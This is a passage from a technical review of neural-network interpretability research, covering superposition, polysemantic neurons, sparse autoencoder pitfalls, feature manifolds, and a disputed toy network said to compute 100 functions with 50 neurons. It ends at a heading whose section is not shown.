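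They contrast it with a network trained to output the direction from one US city to another. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so the network had no correlations to learn. Its representations still formed a map, because it represented each city's two coordinates linearly. Accuracy fell only from 98 to 93 percent when the researchers kept just the two directions encoding these coordinates, but to 22 percent when they removed them. The map can represent a thousand cities as different values of the same two features, so it doesn't require superposition.

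Prieto and colleagues suggest telling the two cases apart by checking whether the shape matches how often the items occur together. This is harder in a language model, where the days and months occur in correlated patterns and are also used as values in calculations.

It's also uncertain whether the weekday circle is continuous. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved representations gradually around the circle and found that the model's behaviour changed in steps, with a stable position at each of the seven days. They found no representations between those positions when they tested time of day, uncertainty about the day and natural text. They conclude that the circle behaves more like seven discrete states than a continuous ring.

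Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, had reported that output probabilities changed smoothly when they moved the representations of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B between days such as Wednesday and Thursday. The two findings may be compatible, since a probability can change smoothly but mostly near the midpoint. But Gupta and colleagues tested the space between the days more directly, and their result weakens the case for a continuous variable. It doesn't show that the days are seven independent features, because seven mutually exclusive states can still be values of one variable.

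### Curves that look like many features

Researchers call a smooth, curved set of representations a manifold. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes one in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, found by studying how the model predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. To predict them, the model has to track how many characters have appeared since the last line break.

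The average activation vectors for values of this count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95 percent of their variance took six dimensions. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but that doesn't mean the model stores it along one direction. Height alone can show how far someone has climbed a spiral staircase, even though the steps also go round. When the researchers changed the position within those six dimensions to match a different count, the model changed its prediction of a line break.

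A sparse dictionary described the same curve with ten features. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters, and usually two were active at once. Gurnee and colleagues also trained 150 probes, one for each count. An analyst could therefore report ten features, or even 150, with overlapping directions in six dimensions. The probes also responded faintly to some counts far from their own, which looks like interference. The researchers call this pattern ringing and attribute it to fitting a long curve into few dimensions while keeping different counts distinguishable.

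These ten apparent features do not meet the independence requirement, because the same count determines all their activations. Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten entries and the curve as two valid descriptions of one representation. The entries may be convenient for tracing a calculation.

The overlap between neighbouring points can carry information. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that, under certain assumptions, the cosine similarity of two representations reflects the shortest path between them along the manifold. If so, an analyst who treats all overlap as interference would discard information about which values are close together.

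A layer can also hold several manifolds in superposition. Bhalla and colleagues describe an activation vector as the sum of one point from each of a few active manifolds. A manifold that spans k dimensions counts as k, and the manifolds are in superposition when their total exceeds the number of dimensions in the layer. For example, 400 circles span two dimensions each, for a total of 800, so they would be in superposition in a layer with 768 dimensions. Engels and colleagues had proposed a similar revision, in which the superposed features can have a few dimensions instead of just one.

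The number of active SAE entries can be misleading for this count. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial mixtures of known shapes and found that the result depended on how many entries could be active at once. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of the research, describes three outcomes. In "shattering", separate entries represent different points on a manifold. In "compact capture", a small set of entries acts as coordinates for the whole manifold. "Dilution" lies between them, with many partly shared entries. SAEs trained on real language models showed dilution. For example, on a manifold for temperature, one entry responded to cold weather and another to extreme heat. Counting both would treat two regions of one feature as two features.

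To avoid this, Bhalla and colleagues looked for groups of entries with a strong tendency to activate together or to exclude one another. On the artificial data, these groups recovered the original shapes. In language models, the method is less reliable because one entry may respond to parts of several manifolds.

### Dense binary codes

An even simpler test for superposition is to count the patterns that a linear threshold can detect, and the highly distributed code for Thorpe's shapes passes it. Suppose one object has the pattern 1011, with only the second of the four neurons off. Adding the first, third and fourth activations and subtracting the second gives 3 for this pattern and at most 2 for any other, so a threshold of 2.5 detects it perfectly. Similar detectors exist for all 16 patterns, which suggests 16 features in four dimensions.

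Olah calls this code maximal superposition, but it does not meet the stricter definition, which requires linear features with independent strengths. The object with the pattern 0000 has no direction. Adding the patterns 1000 and 0100 gives 1100, which represents a third object rather than the first two together. A halved pattern does not represent a weaker version of its object.

Counting the states that a layer can distinguish therefore differs from counting its features. Shi and colleagues make this point with a formula for coordinates of limited precision. If two coordinates run from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, each has 21 values, and together they have 441 states. If each state counted as a feature, almost any layer would have more features than dimensions. The 16 patterns of four on-off neurons can also be described as four on-off features, each with its own neuron. To choose between the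 descriptions, an analyst has to find out whether later layers respond to whole patterns or to the neurons separately.

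## Ruling out other reasons why a neuron responds to many things

Superposition can produce polysemantic neurons, but so can several other causes. The task may require neurons that combine its inputs, two features may be correlated in the data, or training may put two features on one neuron by accident. The analyst may also have mistaken a neuron's single meaning for two. Sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for separating features, can add further complications.

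### When the task needs a mixture

The four-neuron network that Chan trained to multiply two numbers relies on xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²]. If x is 3 and y is 2, the sum is 5, the difference is 1, and (25 − 1)/4 = 6. The crudest way to approximate the squares with ReLUs is to replace each one with an absolute value, which takes two neurons per square:

A = ReLU(x + y), B = ReLU(−x − y), C = ReLU(x − y), D = ReLU(y − x)

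output = ½(A + B − C − D)

| x, y | A | B | C | D | Output | True product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2, 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The last row is wrong because an absolute value grows more slowly than a square. The networks Chan trained approximated the square in different ways, depending on the data distribution.

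If an analyst changes one input at a time, neuron A looks like a detector for "large x or large y", and all four neurons respond to both inputs. But the layer has more than enough neurons to represent two variables, and a linear readout recovers both exactly, with x = ½(A − B + C − D) and y = ½(A − B − C + D). For the fourth row, these give 1 and −0.5. The two readout directions are perpendicular, so x and y don't interfere.

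Changing both inputs together shows that neuron A responds to their sum, since its activation is 1 at (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). The output weights show how the network uses this sum. They add the two neurons that depend on x + y and subtract the two that depend on x − y.

Chan concedes that one could call x + y and x − y the natural features, in which case the neurons were never polysemantic. He thinks such mixtures explain some neurons that researchers call polysemantic, but not the clearest cases in language models.

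### Features that occur together

A network gains little by separating two features that nearly always appear together. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If one neuron stores their sum, a linear readout of that neuron explains (1 + 0.9)/2, or 95 percent, of the variance of each. A second neuron would add only the remaining 5 percent, which may barely improve the network's performance.

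Chan points to a toy experiment by Elhage and colleagues, who gave a two-dimensional model six features in three correlated pairs. When the features were dense and correlated enough, the model represented only three. He adds that this setup resembles the residual stream more than a layer of MLP neurons.

People can easily miss such correlations. For example, photographs contain traces of the camera and of later processing, which may link subjects that look unrelated. But Chan doubts that correlation explains why some language-model neurons respond strongly to things that are almost certainly unrelated.

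To test this explanation, an analyst needs inputs that contain only one of the features. If the network has merged them, the neuron should respond to either one alone, and a probe anywhere in the layer should do poorly at telling them apart. If the probe does well, the layer represents both features, and the neuron's response to both needs another explanation. Such inputs are rare by definition, so the analyst may have to construct them.

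### Accidents of training

Training can put two features on the same neuron even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity. An earlier report by the same researchers, *Incidental polysemanticity*, described the mechanism using a small autoencoder with at least as many neurons as features. Every training input contained exactly one feature, and a penalty on the activations pushed the network toward using few neurons.

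At the start, each neuron has a small random weight for every feature. Training to reconstruct the input strengthens each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all weights by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones disappear, until a single neuron represents each feature.

By chance, one neuron may start with the largest weight for two unrelated features, such as dogs and airplanes. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and the neuron stops representing at least one of them. If the signs are opposite, dogs set the neuron to +1 and airplanes set it to −1. A ReLU at the output then removes the false reading for the other feature, whichever one is present, so nothing in training moves the features to separate neurons.

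With n features and m neurons, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. The two features in a pair have the same leading neuron with probability 1/m, and their signs are opposite half the time, so the expected number of shared neurons is about n²/(4m). For 256 features, that is 64 in a layer of 256 neurons and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range followed the formula fairly closely. Reducing the expected number to one would take about 16,000 neurons.

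The toy model makes such accidents unusually likely. *Incidental polysemanticity* acknowledges that few networks are trained with this penalty on activations. Features in real data also sometimes occur together. A commenter on the report predicted that the shared neurons would largely disappear if features co-occurred often enough. One of the researchers replied that most unrelated features co-occur very rarely, but agreed that the effect needed measuring. Lecomte and colleagues later identified noise in the neurons as another possible cause.

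Chan found similar mixtures in networks with one hidden layer trained on other tasks, such as computing absolute values or detecting when both members of a pair were present. A perfect solution existed in which the features lined up with the neurons, but with many training settings the networks got stuck on slightly worse solutions. Networks wide enough to reach zero error still learned polysemantic solutions. He suggests that sparsity contributes to this, because mixing two features that seldom occur together rarely causes errors. He considers accidents of training one of the most likely alternatives to superposition in real networks.

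The geometry of features that share a neuron doesn't show why they share it. Dogs at +1 and airplanes at −1 form an antipodal pair, as two features in superposition might. Retraining from new random weights can at least separate accidental mixtures from those caused by the task or by correlated data. Accidental mixtures should pair different features after retraining, while the others should return.

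Superposed features, like features that share a neuron by accident, may pair up differently after retraining, so telling the two apart requires changing the layer's width. Superposition is no longer necessary once the layer has as many neurons as features, but accidental sharing declines slowly as the layer widens and can persist far beyond that point.

Both explanations predict that fewer features will share a neuron as the network gets wider, so observing that decline isn't enough to tell them apart. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) spread a fixed number of nonzero weights over more neurons, which reduced interference and improved performance where interference had been limiting it. But its analysis predicts fewer collisions even if the weights are divided among neurons at random. The two explanations differ in how many neurons it takes for the sharing to stop, and estimating that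 number requires some idea of how many features there are.

### When the analyst has the wrong categories

A neuron that fires for both "river bank" and "investment bank" may simply detect the word "bank", even though it looks polysemantic to someone sorting inputs by meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested how often this happens by comparing pairs of sentences in a two-by-two design.

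| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "Bank" as a lender in both sentences | "Bank" as a lender, then as a riverside |
| **Different word** | A word and its synonym | Two unrelated words |

They took 407 words with at least two meanings from a collection of text in which people had labelled each word's sense. For each pair of sentences, they measured the cosine similarity of the MLP activations at the target word. If neurons respond mainly to meaning, synonyms should produce more similar activations than one word used in two senses.

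The opposite happened in all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms. The difference is 45 percent of the gap between the most similar condition (same word and meaning) and the least similar (neither shared). In GPT-2, this figure fell from 74 percent in the first layer to 29 percent in the last.

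Part of the effect exists before the first layer, since GPT-2's embeddings, which ignore context, already produce a figure of 71 percent. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the MLPs amplify the effect, because the first layer's figure is higher than the embeddings' in every model that reads text from left to right. But in GPT-2 it is only about 2 points higher, and the figures for later layers fall well below the embeddings'. The evidence fits a simpler account, in which early layers carry over the word's identity from the embeddings and later layers gradually add its meaning.

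Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not remove the problem. Among the SAE dictionary entries active for an ambiguous word, 18 to 36 percent responded about equally to both of its senses, depending on the layer and model. These percentages apply only to the active entries, not to whole dictionaries. An SAE with 128,000 entries gave nearly the same percentages as one with 32,000.

These percentages depend on a rough classification. An entry counts as blind to sense if its average activations for the two senses differ by less than half a standard deviation. With about ten sentences per sense, the sampling error in that difference is roughly 0.45 standard deviations, nearly as large as the cutoff, so many individual entries could be misclassified.

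One example is also hard to interpret as a word detector. It responded equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "cell", but it fired on 47.5 percent of all inputs, which is too often to identify any of those words.

Other tests support the distinction between form and meaning more directly. Probes identified the correct sense of a word 91 percent of the time from GPT-2's sense-selective neurons, but 42 percent of the time from its sense-blind neurons. They identified the word itself about 85 percent of the time from either group. Replacing the activations of sense-selective neurons with their averages reduced GPT-2's accuracy at choosing a word's sense by 8 percentage points, while doing the same to sense-blind neurons reduced it by less than 1 point.

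In 2024, Chan lacked a demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model. Ait Hou and Hwa come closest to providing one. They show that a real neuron can seem to combine two concepts when it tracks a single word. But a neuron that detects "bank" might also respond to unrelated words, and the layer might hold more word detectors than it has neurons. Ruling out these possibilities would require a nearly complete list of what the layer represents. Their correction for word form reclassified only 6.5 to 10.4 percent of the GPT-2 neurons that a standard score had labelled polysemantic. They regard this figure as a lower bound, and they don't deny that superposition exists.

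The same mistake is possible with images. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) scored the channels in two layers of an image network and found that those in the later layer were much more polysemantic. It attributes this partly to superposition, but the later channels also responded to more abstract and complex properties, which people find harder to recognise as a single category.

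An analyst can check for this by looking for what the strongest examples share apart from meaning, such as a word, a spelling, a position or a format. They can then vary that property and the meaning separately, as in the two-by-two design.

### Feature splitting

Feature splitting occurs when an SAE describes one feature with several narrower entries. Suppose a network represents "dog" along (1, 0) and size along the other axis, with large dogs at (1, 0.5) and small dogs at (1, −0.5). A dictionary with separate entries for "dog", "large" and "small" uses two entries for a large dog, with strengths 1 and 0.5. A dictionary with one entry for "large dog" and another for "small dog" uses only one, with strength √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12. Both reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the sparsity penalty favours the second because its total strength is 1.12 rather than 1.5. The second dictionary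 has no entry for dogs in general, although the network represents them along a single direction.

An SAE can also make the opposite error, called hedging, in which one entry mixes several features. Earlier researchers attributed splitting to the sparsity constraint in wide SAEs, and hedging to the need to keep reconstruction error low. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues from a mathematical model that the sparsity constraint and the need for low reconstruction error together cause both errors, and that both can occur in narrow SAEs.

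It also argues that the cause is how often features occur together, rather than whether they are correlated. For example, two independent features that are each present on 80 percent of inputs are uncorrelated, but they occur together on 64 percent of inputs. An analyst who finds no correlation between two features therefore can't assume that the SAE has separated them.

A curved feature can also be spread across several entries, as when ten entries covered the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In either case, counting entries overestimates the number of features. Shi and colleagues note that an SAE can score well while splitting one of the network's features into several entries, so standard scores may not reveal the problem.

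Training SAEs of several sizes helps show which entries are stable. If one entry in a small dictionary splits into five in a large one, the analyst can change each of the five separately and compare the effects on the output. Similar effects suggest that the network uses one feature, while different effects suggest that the larger dictionary reflects a real distinction.

### SAEs on random networks

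SAEs can find interpretable entries in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several random versions. One had the model's weights from before training. Two others had weights redrawn at random to match the average and spread of the trained weights, and only one of these kept the original embeddings.

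A language model described 100 entries from each SAE, based on text that activated each one. It then used each description to judge whether highlighted words in other passages had activated the entry. Scores for the trained and random models were often similar, especially among the larger models. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so a word no longer had a consistent starting vector. Scores then fell almost to chance.

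The interpretable entries in the control may come from the text itself, which is sparse because any particular word is absent from most passages. If an activation vector is Dz, where D holds the feature directions and only a few entries of z are active, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z. The directions change, but the same few entries remain active, and an SAE can find them again. Random networks may also add sparse structure. Heap and colleagues found that passing either word vectors or random noise through an untrained MLP made them easier to reconstruct with few entries.

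The trained and random models did differ in what their entries responded to. In random models, an entry often fired on a single token, such as "trainers" or "papers". In trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these entries still had accurate descriptions. The average score did not show this difference. Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are insufficient, not that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

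Other comparisons have separated trained from random networks more clearly. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study in which description scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers, and another in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. A commenter in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that several interpretability researchers accepted Heap and colleagues' results but thought they were partly due to how the descriptions were written and scored. This would limit what can be learned about SAEs from the experiment, but it would also weaken any study that relied on those scores.

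### Random dictionaries on trained networks

A different baseline keeps the trained network and makes part of the SAE random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) applied this baseline to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. One version fixed the dictionary's directions at random values and trained only the rest of the SAE. A "soft-frozen" version let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above.

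| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen directions | Fixed random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 |

The soft-frozen version also scored 0.88 for the accuracy of its descriptions, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. These close results are less surprising given that the soft-frozen directions are far from random. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still move far enough towards a target to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with it. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

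The fixed directions are the real random baseline, and they did clearly worse on both measures in the table. But they matched the trained SAE at predicting a label from one entry, where both had an accuracy of 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of entries will match a label by chance.

Their artificial data show more directly that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well without recovering the true features. They generated vectors from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds of SAE explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The fourth kind, which fixes the number of active entries for each input, recovered 99.9 percent, so the data contained enough information to recover them. When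 some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the first three kinds recovered 7 to 9 percent and the fourth recovered 43 percent. All four mainly found the most common features.

The benchmarks also need testing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines the measures in SAEBench, a standard collection of SAE tests. It checks whether scores stay stable when a test is repeated on the same SAE, and whether they match the known truth on artificial data. The artificial tests included SAEs with random weights or shuffled directions, and a perfect one built from the true features. Two measures failed more than one check, and the paper recommends that researchers stop using them. Both were meant to show whether removing certain entries affects a targeted concept.

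### A checklist of controls

Before attributing a polysemantic neuron to superposition, an analyst can run these checks, roughly in order of cost:

1. Look for a word, format or position that the neuron's strongest examples share, and vary it separately from their meaning.
2. Change the suspected features together as well as one at a time, to see whether the neuron tracks a sum or difference that later layers use.
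3. Test inputs that contain one suspected feature without the other.
4. Repeat any SAE analysis on the same architecture with random weights, and on the trained network with fixed random directions.
5. Train SAEs of different sizes, and group entries that have the same effect on the output.
6. Where retraining is affordable, use new random weights and then more neurons, and record which mixtures return.

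## A disputed case of 100 functions computed with 50 neurons

In early 2025, researchers described a small network that appeared to compute 100 nonlinear functions with 50 neurons. Within months, another team traced its advantage to a side effect of the architecture. A modified version, published in July 2026, probably does compute 100 nonlinear functions with 50 neurons.

The dispute was about computation in superposition, which means computing more nonlinear functions of sparse inputs than a layer has nonlinear units. This is harder than storing features in overlapping directions, because each neuron's ReLU has to help compute several functions.

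### What theory allows

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a task with many on-off inputs, of which only a few are on at once. For every pair of inputs, the network must report whether both are on. The obvious solution gives each pair its own neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which outputs 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. With 100 inputs, this takes 4,950 neurons, one per pair.

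Their alternative connects each neuron to a small random subset of the inputs. Each neuron adds up its inputs and subtracts 1, so it fires when at least two of them are on. To check whether inputs 1 and 2 are both on, a readout averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both. If there are 20 such neurons and only inputs 1 and 2 are on, each neuron outputs 1, so the average is 1. If inputs 1 and 7 are on instead, only the neurons among the 20 that are also connected to input 7 fire. If there is one of these, the average is 0.05, close to the correct answer of 0.

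If the error and the number of active inputs are fixed, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the total number of inputs. Hänni and colleagues also designed layers that reduce accumulated error, so a network can perform many steps in sequence. With these layers, a deep network of width d can imitate a logical circuit with about d^1.5 values at each step, ignoring logarithmic factors.

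In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that a layer of n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, although it can store exponentially many. Part of their argument is that the weights must hold enough bits to specify what the network computes. If one architecture must be able to put m features into any order, depending on its weights, then the weights must specify one of m! orders, which takes about m log m bits. A layer with n × n weights of fixed precision holds on the order of n² bits, so n² must be at least about m log m. They also proved a similar bound for pairs of on-off inputs, and extended both bounds to networks that make some mistakes.

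This limit assumes that the inputs and outputs are also compressed into n dimensions, so it doesn't rule out computing 100 functions with 50 neurons when every input and output has its own coordinate. In that case, the weight matrices grow with the number of functions and can hold more information. Adler and Shavit note that an earlier algorithm for this easier case needs fewer neurons than their bound. Such a solution was therefore possible in theory, and the question was whether training had produced one.

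### The original claim

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the network as a test for parameter decomposition. The network has 100 inputs, each of which is zero 99 percent of the time and otherwise drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. For each input x, the correct output is x + ReLU(x).

A fixed random matrix gives each input a direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. A 50-neuron MLP reads from the stream and adds its result back. The network then reads each output along the corresponding input's direction. Because the stream already carries x, the MLP should only have to supply the 100 ReLUs.

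Without superposition, the network could give one neuron to each of 50 functions and ignore the other 50. When an ignored input is active, the squared error is ReLU(x)². This is zero for negative inputs, which make up half the cases. For positive inputs, it is x², which averages 1/3 between 0 and 1. Each ignored function therefore costs 1/6, and the average over all 100 functions is

½ × 0 + ½ × 1/6 = 1/12 ≈ 0.0833

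The trained network reached a loss of about 0.06 on the same scale. It also handled all 100 inputs in nearly the same way, instead of handling half of them perfectly. For an input of 1, where the correct output is 2, it produced about 1.6. Since one neuron per function could not achieve a loss below 0.0833, each neuron seemed to contribute to more than one function.

The researchers called the behaviour "compressed computation" because they suspected it depended less on sparsity than superposition should, though their experiments were inconclusive. They also explained that they chose a stream of 1,000 dimensions because the trained network beat the baseline at that width.

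### The mixing matrix

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026; first posted online in June 2025) identifies a flaw in this reasoning. The random directions in the residual stream are not exactly perpendicular. In 1,000 dimensions, the dot product of two of them is typically about 0.03 in size, so each output picks up a little of the other inputs before the MLP adds anything.

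If the columns of W are the input directions, the stream alone delivers WᵀWx rather than x. The MLP has to make up the difference, so its real target is

ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − WᵀW

Here I is the identity matrix, and M is the mixing matrix, which adds small amounts of the other inputs to each label. A plain MLP with no residual stream, trained on these labels, reproduced the original results.

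Mixing can make the task easier. An example uses only the linear part of ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, which is x/2, with two inputs and a network that can handle only one direction. Without mixing, the target has strength 0.5 in every direction, so dropping any direction leaves a squared error of 0.5² = 0.25. If mixing adds 0.2 of each input to the other's label, the target has strength 0.7 along the sum of the inputs and 0.3 along their difference. The network can then keep the sum and drop the difference, which leaves a squared error of only 0.3² = 0.09.

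When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing matrix M, the network no longer beat a loss of 0.0833 on sparse inputs. When they replaced M with random matrices with larger and larger entries, the loss fell steadily until the entries had a standard deviation of about 0.03, and then rose. The entries of the original M are about that size.

The researchers also tested whether mixing had only helped the network find a superposed solution that would work without mixing. They took a network trained with mixing and continued training it on clean labels. Its loss immediately returned to the naive level, so the advantage had depended on the mixing itself.

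The weights fit this explanation. Each neuron read and wrote mostly within a 50-dimensional space spanned by the eigenvectors of M with positive eigenvalues. These are the directions that mixing strengthens, like the sum in the two-input example. The network preserved about 50 such directions and strongly reduced the rest.

The researchers also constructed weights from M alone, without training. These weights beat the naive loss for a range of mixing strengths, but by less than the trained network did, and they were less sparse. The experiments show where the advantage came from, but the exact algorithm is still unknown.

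They also explained why the original results had made sparsity seem less important than it was. The original team had tested each network only at the sparsity it was trained on. Testing every network at many levels of sparsity revealed two different solutions. Networks trained on dense inputs used one neuron for each of about half the functions and approximated the others with a constant offset. This solution beat the 0.0833 baseline on dense inputs, while the solution from sparse training beat it on sparse inputs, so every network had beaten the baseline in the original tests.

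The finding also made the network less useful for testing decomposition methods. Two of them, APD and SPD, had split its output weights differently, and nobody could tell which split was right without knowing the network's algorithm.

### Changing the loss

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tried to repair the example in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. Heimersheim had also worked on the critique. The two researchers connected the 100 inputs directly to the 50 neurons and removed the residual connection, so there was no mixing. When trained on the usual squared error, the network still learned half the functions and ignored the rest. They then trained it on the average fourth power of the error.

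Suppose a network has the simpler task of copying 100 inputs through 50 dimensions, and one input has the value 1.

| Strategy | Average squared error | Average fourth-power error |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 50 inputs exactly and ignore 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Copy every input at half strength | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | About 0.06 |

In the second row, the missing half of the signal contributes 0.25 to the squared error. Small false readings on the other 99 outputs contribute another 0.25 in total, so the two strategies tie. Raising the errors to the fourth power makes the small false readings almost irrelevant, and the strategy that treats all inputs equally has a much lower loss.

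The trained network did learn all 100 functions about equally well. To measure this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim divided the standard deviation of the functions' errors by the average error. The result was 0.999 under squared error, as expected when half the functions have almost no error and the rest have a large one. It was between 0.028 and 0.046 for every higher exponent they tried, from 2.5 to 8, so the even learning is not specific to the fourth power. The naive solution's fourth-power loss was about 28 times the trained network's.

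The experiment is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, but this architecture learned it only when the loss penalized large errors more heavily than ordinary regression does.

### Codewords of five to seven neurons

The new network was also easier to explain. Each input has large positive weights, averaging 0.34, to between five and seven neurons, and weights averaging −0.02 to the others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call an input's set of strongly connected neurons its codeword. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords.

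A positive input activates the neurons in its codeword, and the ReLU removes the small negative values elsewhere. A negative input reverses the signs, so the codeword neurons stay off, the others barely respond, and the output is near zero, as the task requires. The output weights are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the matrix that comes nearest to undoing them.

Codewords overlap, so an active input also produces false readings on other outputs. The network reduces these false readings by shrinking all its outputs, so when one input is active and positive, its output is about 0.81 times the correct value.

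To test whether codewords identify inputs, the researchers took the activations one input produced in its codeword and placed them on another input's codeword. They did this for every pair of inputs with equally long codewords. The strongest output always belonged to the input whose codeword they had used. The output weights therefore identify an input by which neurons are active, rather than by the exact sizes of the activations.

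They then rebuilt the network from this description. They kept the codewords but replaced all the weights using three numbers: one value for input weights inside a codeword, one for input weights outside it, and a scale for the pseudoinverse that forms the output weights. The rebuilt network's loss was only 1.13 times the original's. Other versions showed which details mattered:

| Input weights | Output weights | Loss relative to the trained network |
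|---|---|---|
| Trained codewords, two values | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| Trained codewords, every weight fitted separately | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
| Trained codewords, two values | Trained freely | 1.06 |
| Artificial codewords with equal sharing and little overlap, two values | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.12 |
| Random codewords, two values | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.90 |

The artificial codewords did as well as the learned ones. It therefore seems to matter little which neurons an input uses, as long as all neurons carry a similar load and no two codewords overlap much.

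The researchers have not fully explained why the weights inside codewords vary. Forcing the weights to be equal makes the network worse. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about 67 percent of the variation. But when the researchers used artificial codewords, with each neuron belonging to the same number of them, the best weights still varied almost as much. They also have not fully explained the small difference between the output weights and a pseudoinverse.

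They describe the network as a likely example of the random codes that Hänni and colleagues proposed. The match is only partial, because the theory covers functions of pairs of on-off inputs, while this network computes a continuous function of each input separately.

### Two other trained networks

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the pairs task itself, usually with 100 inputs, three of them active, and 1,000 neurons. Every neuron used every input, unlike in the sparse design from theory. The weights took one of two values, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest.

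For any two inputs, this creates four groups of neurons. The table gives each group's output when the neurons have a constant of 0.05 and no other inputs are active.

| Inputs | Both weights 0.1 (A) | 0.1 and −0.25 (B) | −0.25 and 0.1 (C) | Both weights −0.25 (D) | 4(A − B − C + D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither on | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Only the first on | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
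| Only the second on | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both on | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the correct answer in every row. Other active inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over many neurons. An approximate calculation by Newgas suggests that this dense design has smaller errors than the sparse one when few inputs are active. Networks learned the dense design even when they had enough neurons to give each pair its own neuron.

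However, when Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights formed a similar pattern. Learning the two-valued weights lowered the loss only by a constant factor. This fits a proof by Hänni and colleagues that wide layers with random weights already allow a linear readout of every pair. Much of the apparent computation may therefore come from many random nonlinear neurons and a trained readout. For the same reason, a successful probe for a combination of features is weak evidence that a network uses that combination.

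Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, studied a different task. The network receives a few tokens, mixed in random proportions, and must assign equal probability to each of them and zero to all others. The vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions.

The trained network gave each token a random-looking set of neurons. It behaved much like a Bloom filter, a data structure that checks whether an item is in a set and sometimes accepts one that isn't, but never rejects one that is. For example, if the input tokens use neurons {1, 4, 7} and {2, 4, 9}, the active neurons are 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9. A third token that uses neurons {1, 2, 9} has all its neurons active, so the network wrongly includes it. A token that uses {1, 2, 5} gets a much lower score because neuron 5 is inactive.

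Tests on random groups of tokens showed these rare false positives. The strong input weights and the negative output weights also marked exactly the same sets of neurons. The Bloom filter describes the behaviour well but only partly explains the mechanism, because Gibson could not fully explain why the probabilities were so nearly equal. The codeword network makes small errors all the time, whereas this network's output is usually almost exact but occasionally contains a whole extra token.

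### How to test a claim like this

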